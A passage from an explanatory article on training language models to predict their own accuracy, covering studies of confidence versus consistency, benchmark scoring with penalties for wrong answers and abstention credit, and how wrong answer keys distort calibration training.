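In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what a model learns from this sort of training. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering each multiple-choice question, their probability of choosing the right option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without reasoning first.

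After training, the researchers read the model's confidence from its internal activations instead of asking for a percentage. The correlation between this confidence and accuracy on new topics was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated in words. Part of the improvement could come from the change in how they measured confidence.

They then compared the predictions with two properties of each answer. *Accuracy* was the probability the model gave to the correct option. *Consistency* was how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

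consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. The model's accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is correct and 1% if it is wrong. A prediction of accuracy based only on consistency would be the same in both cases.

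On arithmetic questions similar to those used in training, the predictions tracked accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from topics left out of the training, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency more closely than accuracy when tested on medicine or academic subjects.

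Errors a model makes every time are therefore the hardest to catch. On many medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B almost always chose the same wrong option, yet predicted a high chance of success. Yax and colleagues argue that a false belief and a true one can produce the same internal signal, so it may be impossible to detect such errors from the model's internal signals. A user would need outside evidence, such as a published measurement or an experiment.

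Consistency had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, so it is still a useful guide when a model is usually right about the questions it answers consistently. A model that reasons before answering might catch some errors that these models could not, for instance by checking a calculation, but the study did not test that.

### Stating the penalty in the test

A different approach is to change how exams score answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t and the penalty that goes with it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. The average score for answering, with a chance q of being right, is:

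q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 (2 in the paper, apparently by mistake) and 90% gives 9. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer at the 50% threshold, where it would gain 0.6 points on average, but not at the 90% threshold, where it would lose 1.

Researchers would vary the threshold and check whether, as the penalty rises, the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of those right. The paper calls this "behavioral calibration", and it doesn't require the model to state a percentage. In the later *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations and suggest making such versions of existing benchmarks. Neither GPQA nor Humanity's Last Exam gives credit for "I don't know" in its accuracy score.

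The 2025 paper reports no trial and leaves open whether existing models would pass. In the nearest experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, half a point for abstaining and none for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentives as a 50% threshold. They then told the model never to abstain and to state its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 31, compared with 37 after ordinary training and 3 after RLCR.

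That result is weak evidence against the proposal, because the test measured stated percentages, not decisions to abstain. Damani and colleagues point out that a single threshold teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. Training with many thresholds, each stated in the question, might teach finer distinctions.

Guo and colleagues tried a related reward that penalized wrong answers less if the model had flagged uncertainty while reasoning. The share of wrong answers with such a flag rose from 38% to 59%.

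### From small models to expert exams

None of these training experiments used a frontier model. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, CalibSFT's main tests used one with 8 billion, and Yax and colleagues describe theirs as having 3 to 9 billion. Only Damani and colleagues used GPQA, and none of the studies used Humanity's Last Exam or ChemBench. Larger models might learn to judge unfamiliar questions better, or they might make their remaining mistakes more consistently.

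Users can't retrain a closed model themselves, so a chemist would normally have to correct its confidence percentages using questions with known answers from the same kind of work. The developer could train the model, but would need many expert-level questions that it still gets wrong and reliable answers to them.

Wrong answer keys would distort the training, because the reward depends on whether an answer is marked right, not on whether it is true. If 15% of the keys in a training set were wrong, close to the organisers' estimate for Humanity's Last Exam, and the questions gave no sign of which ones, a model that always gave the true answer would get the highest reward by stating 85% confidence.
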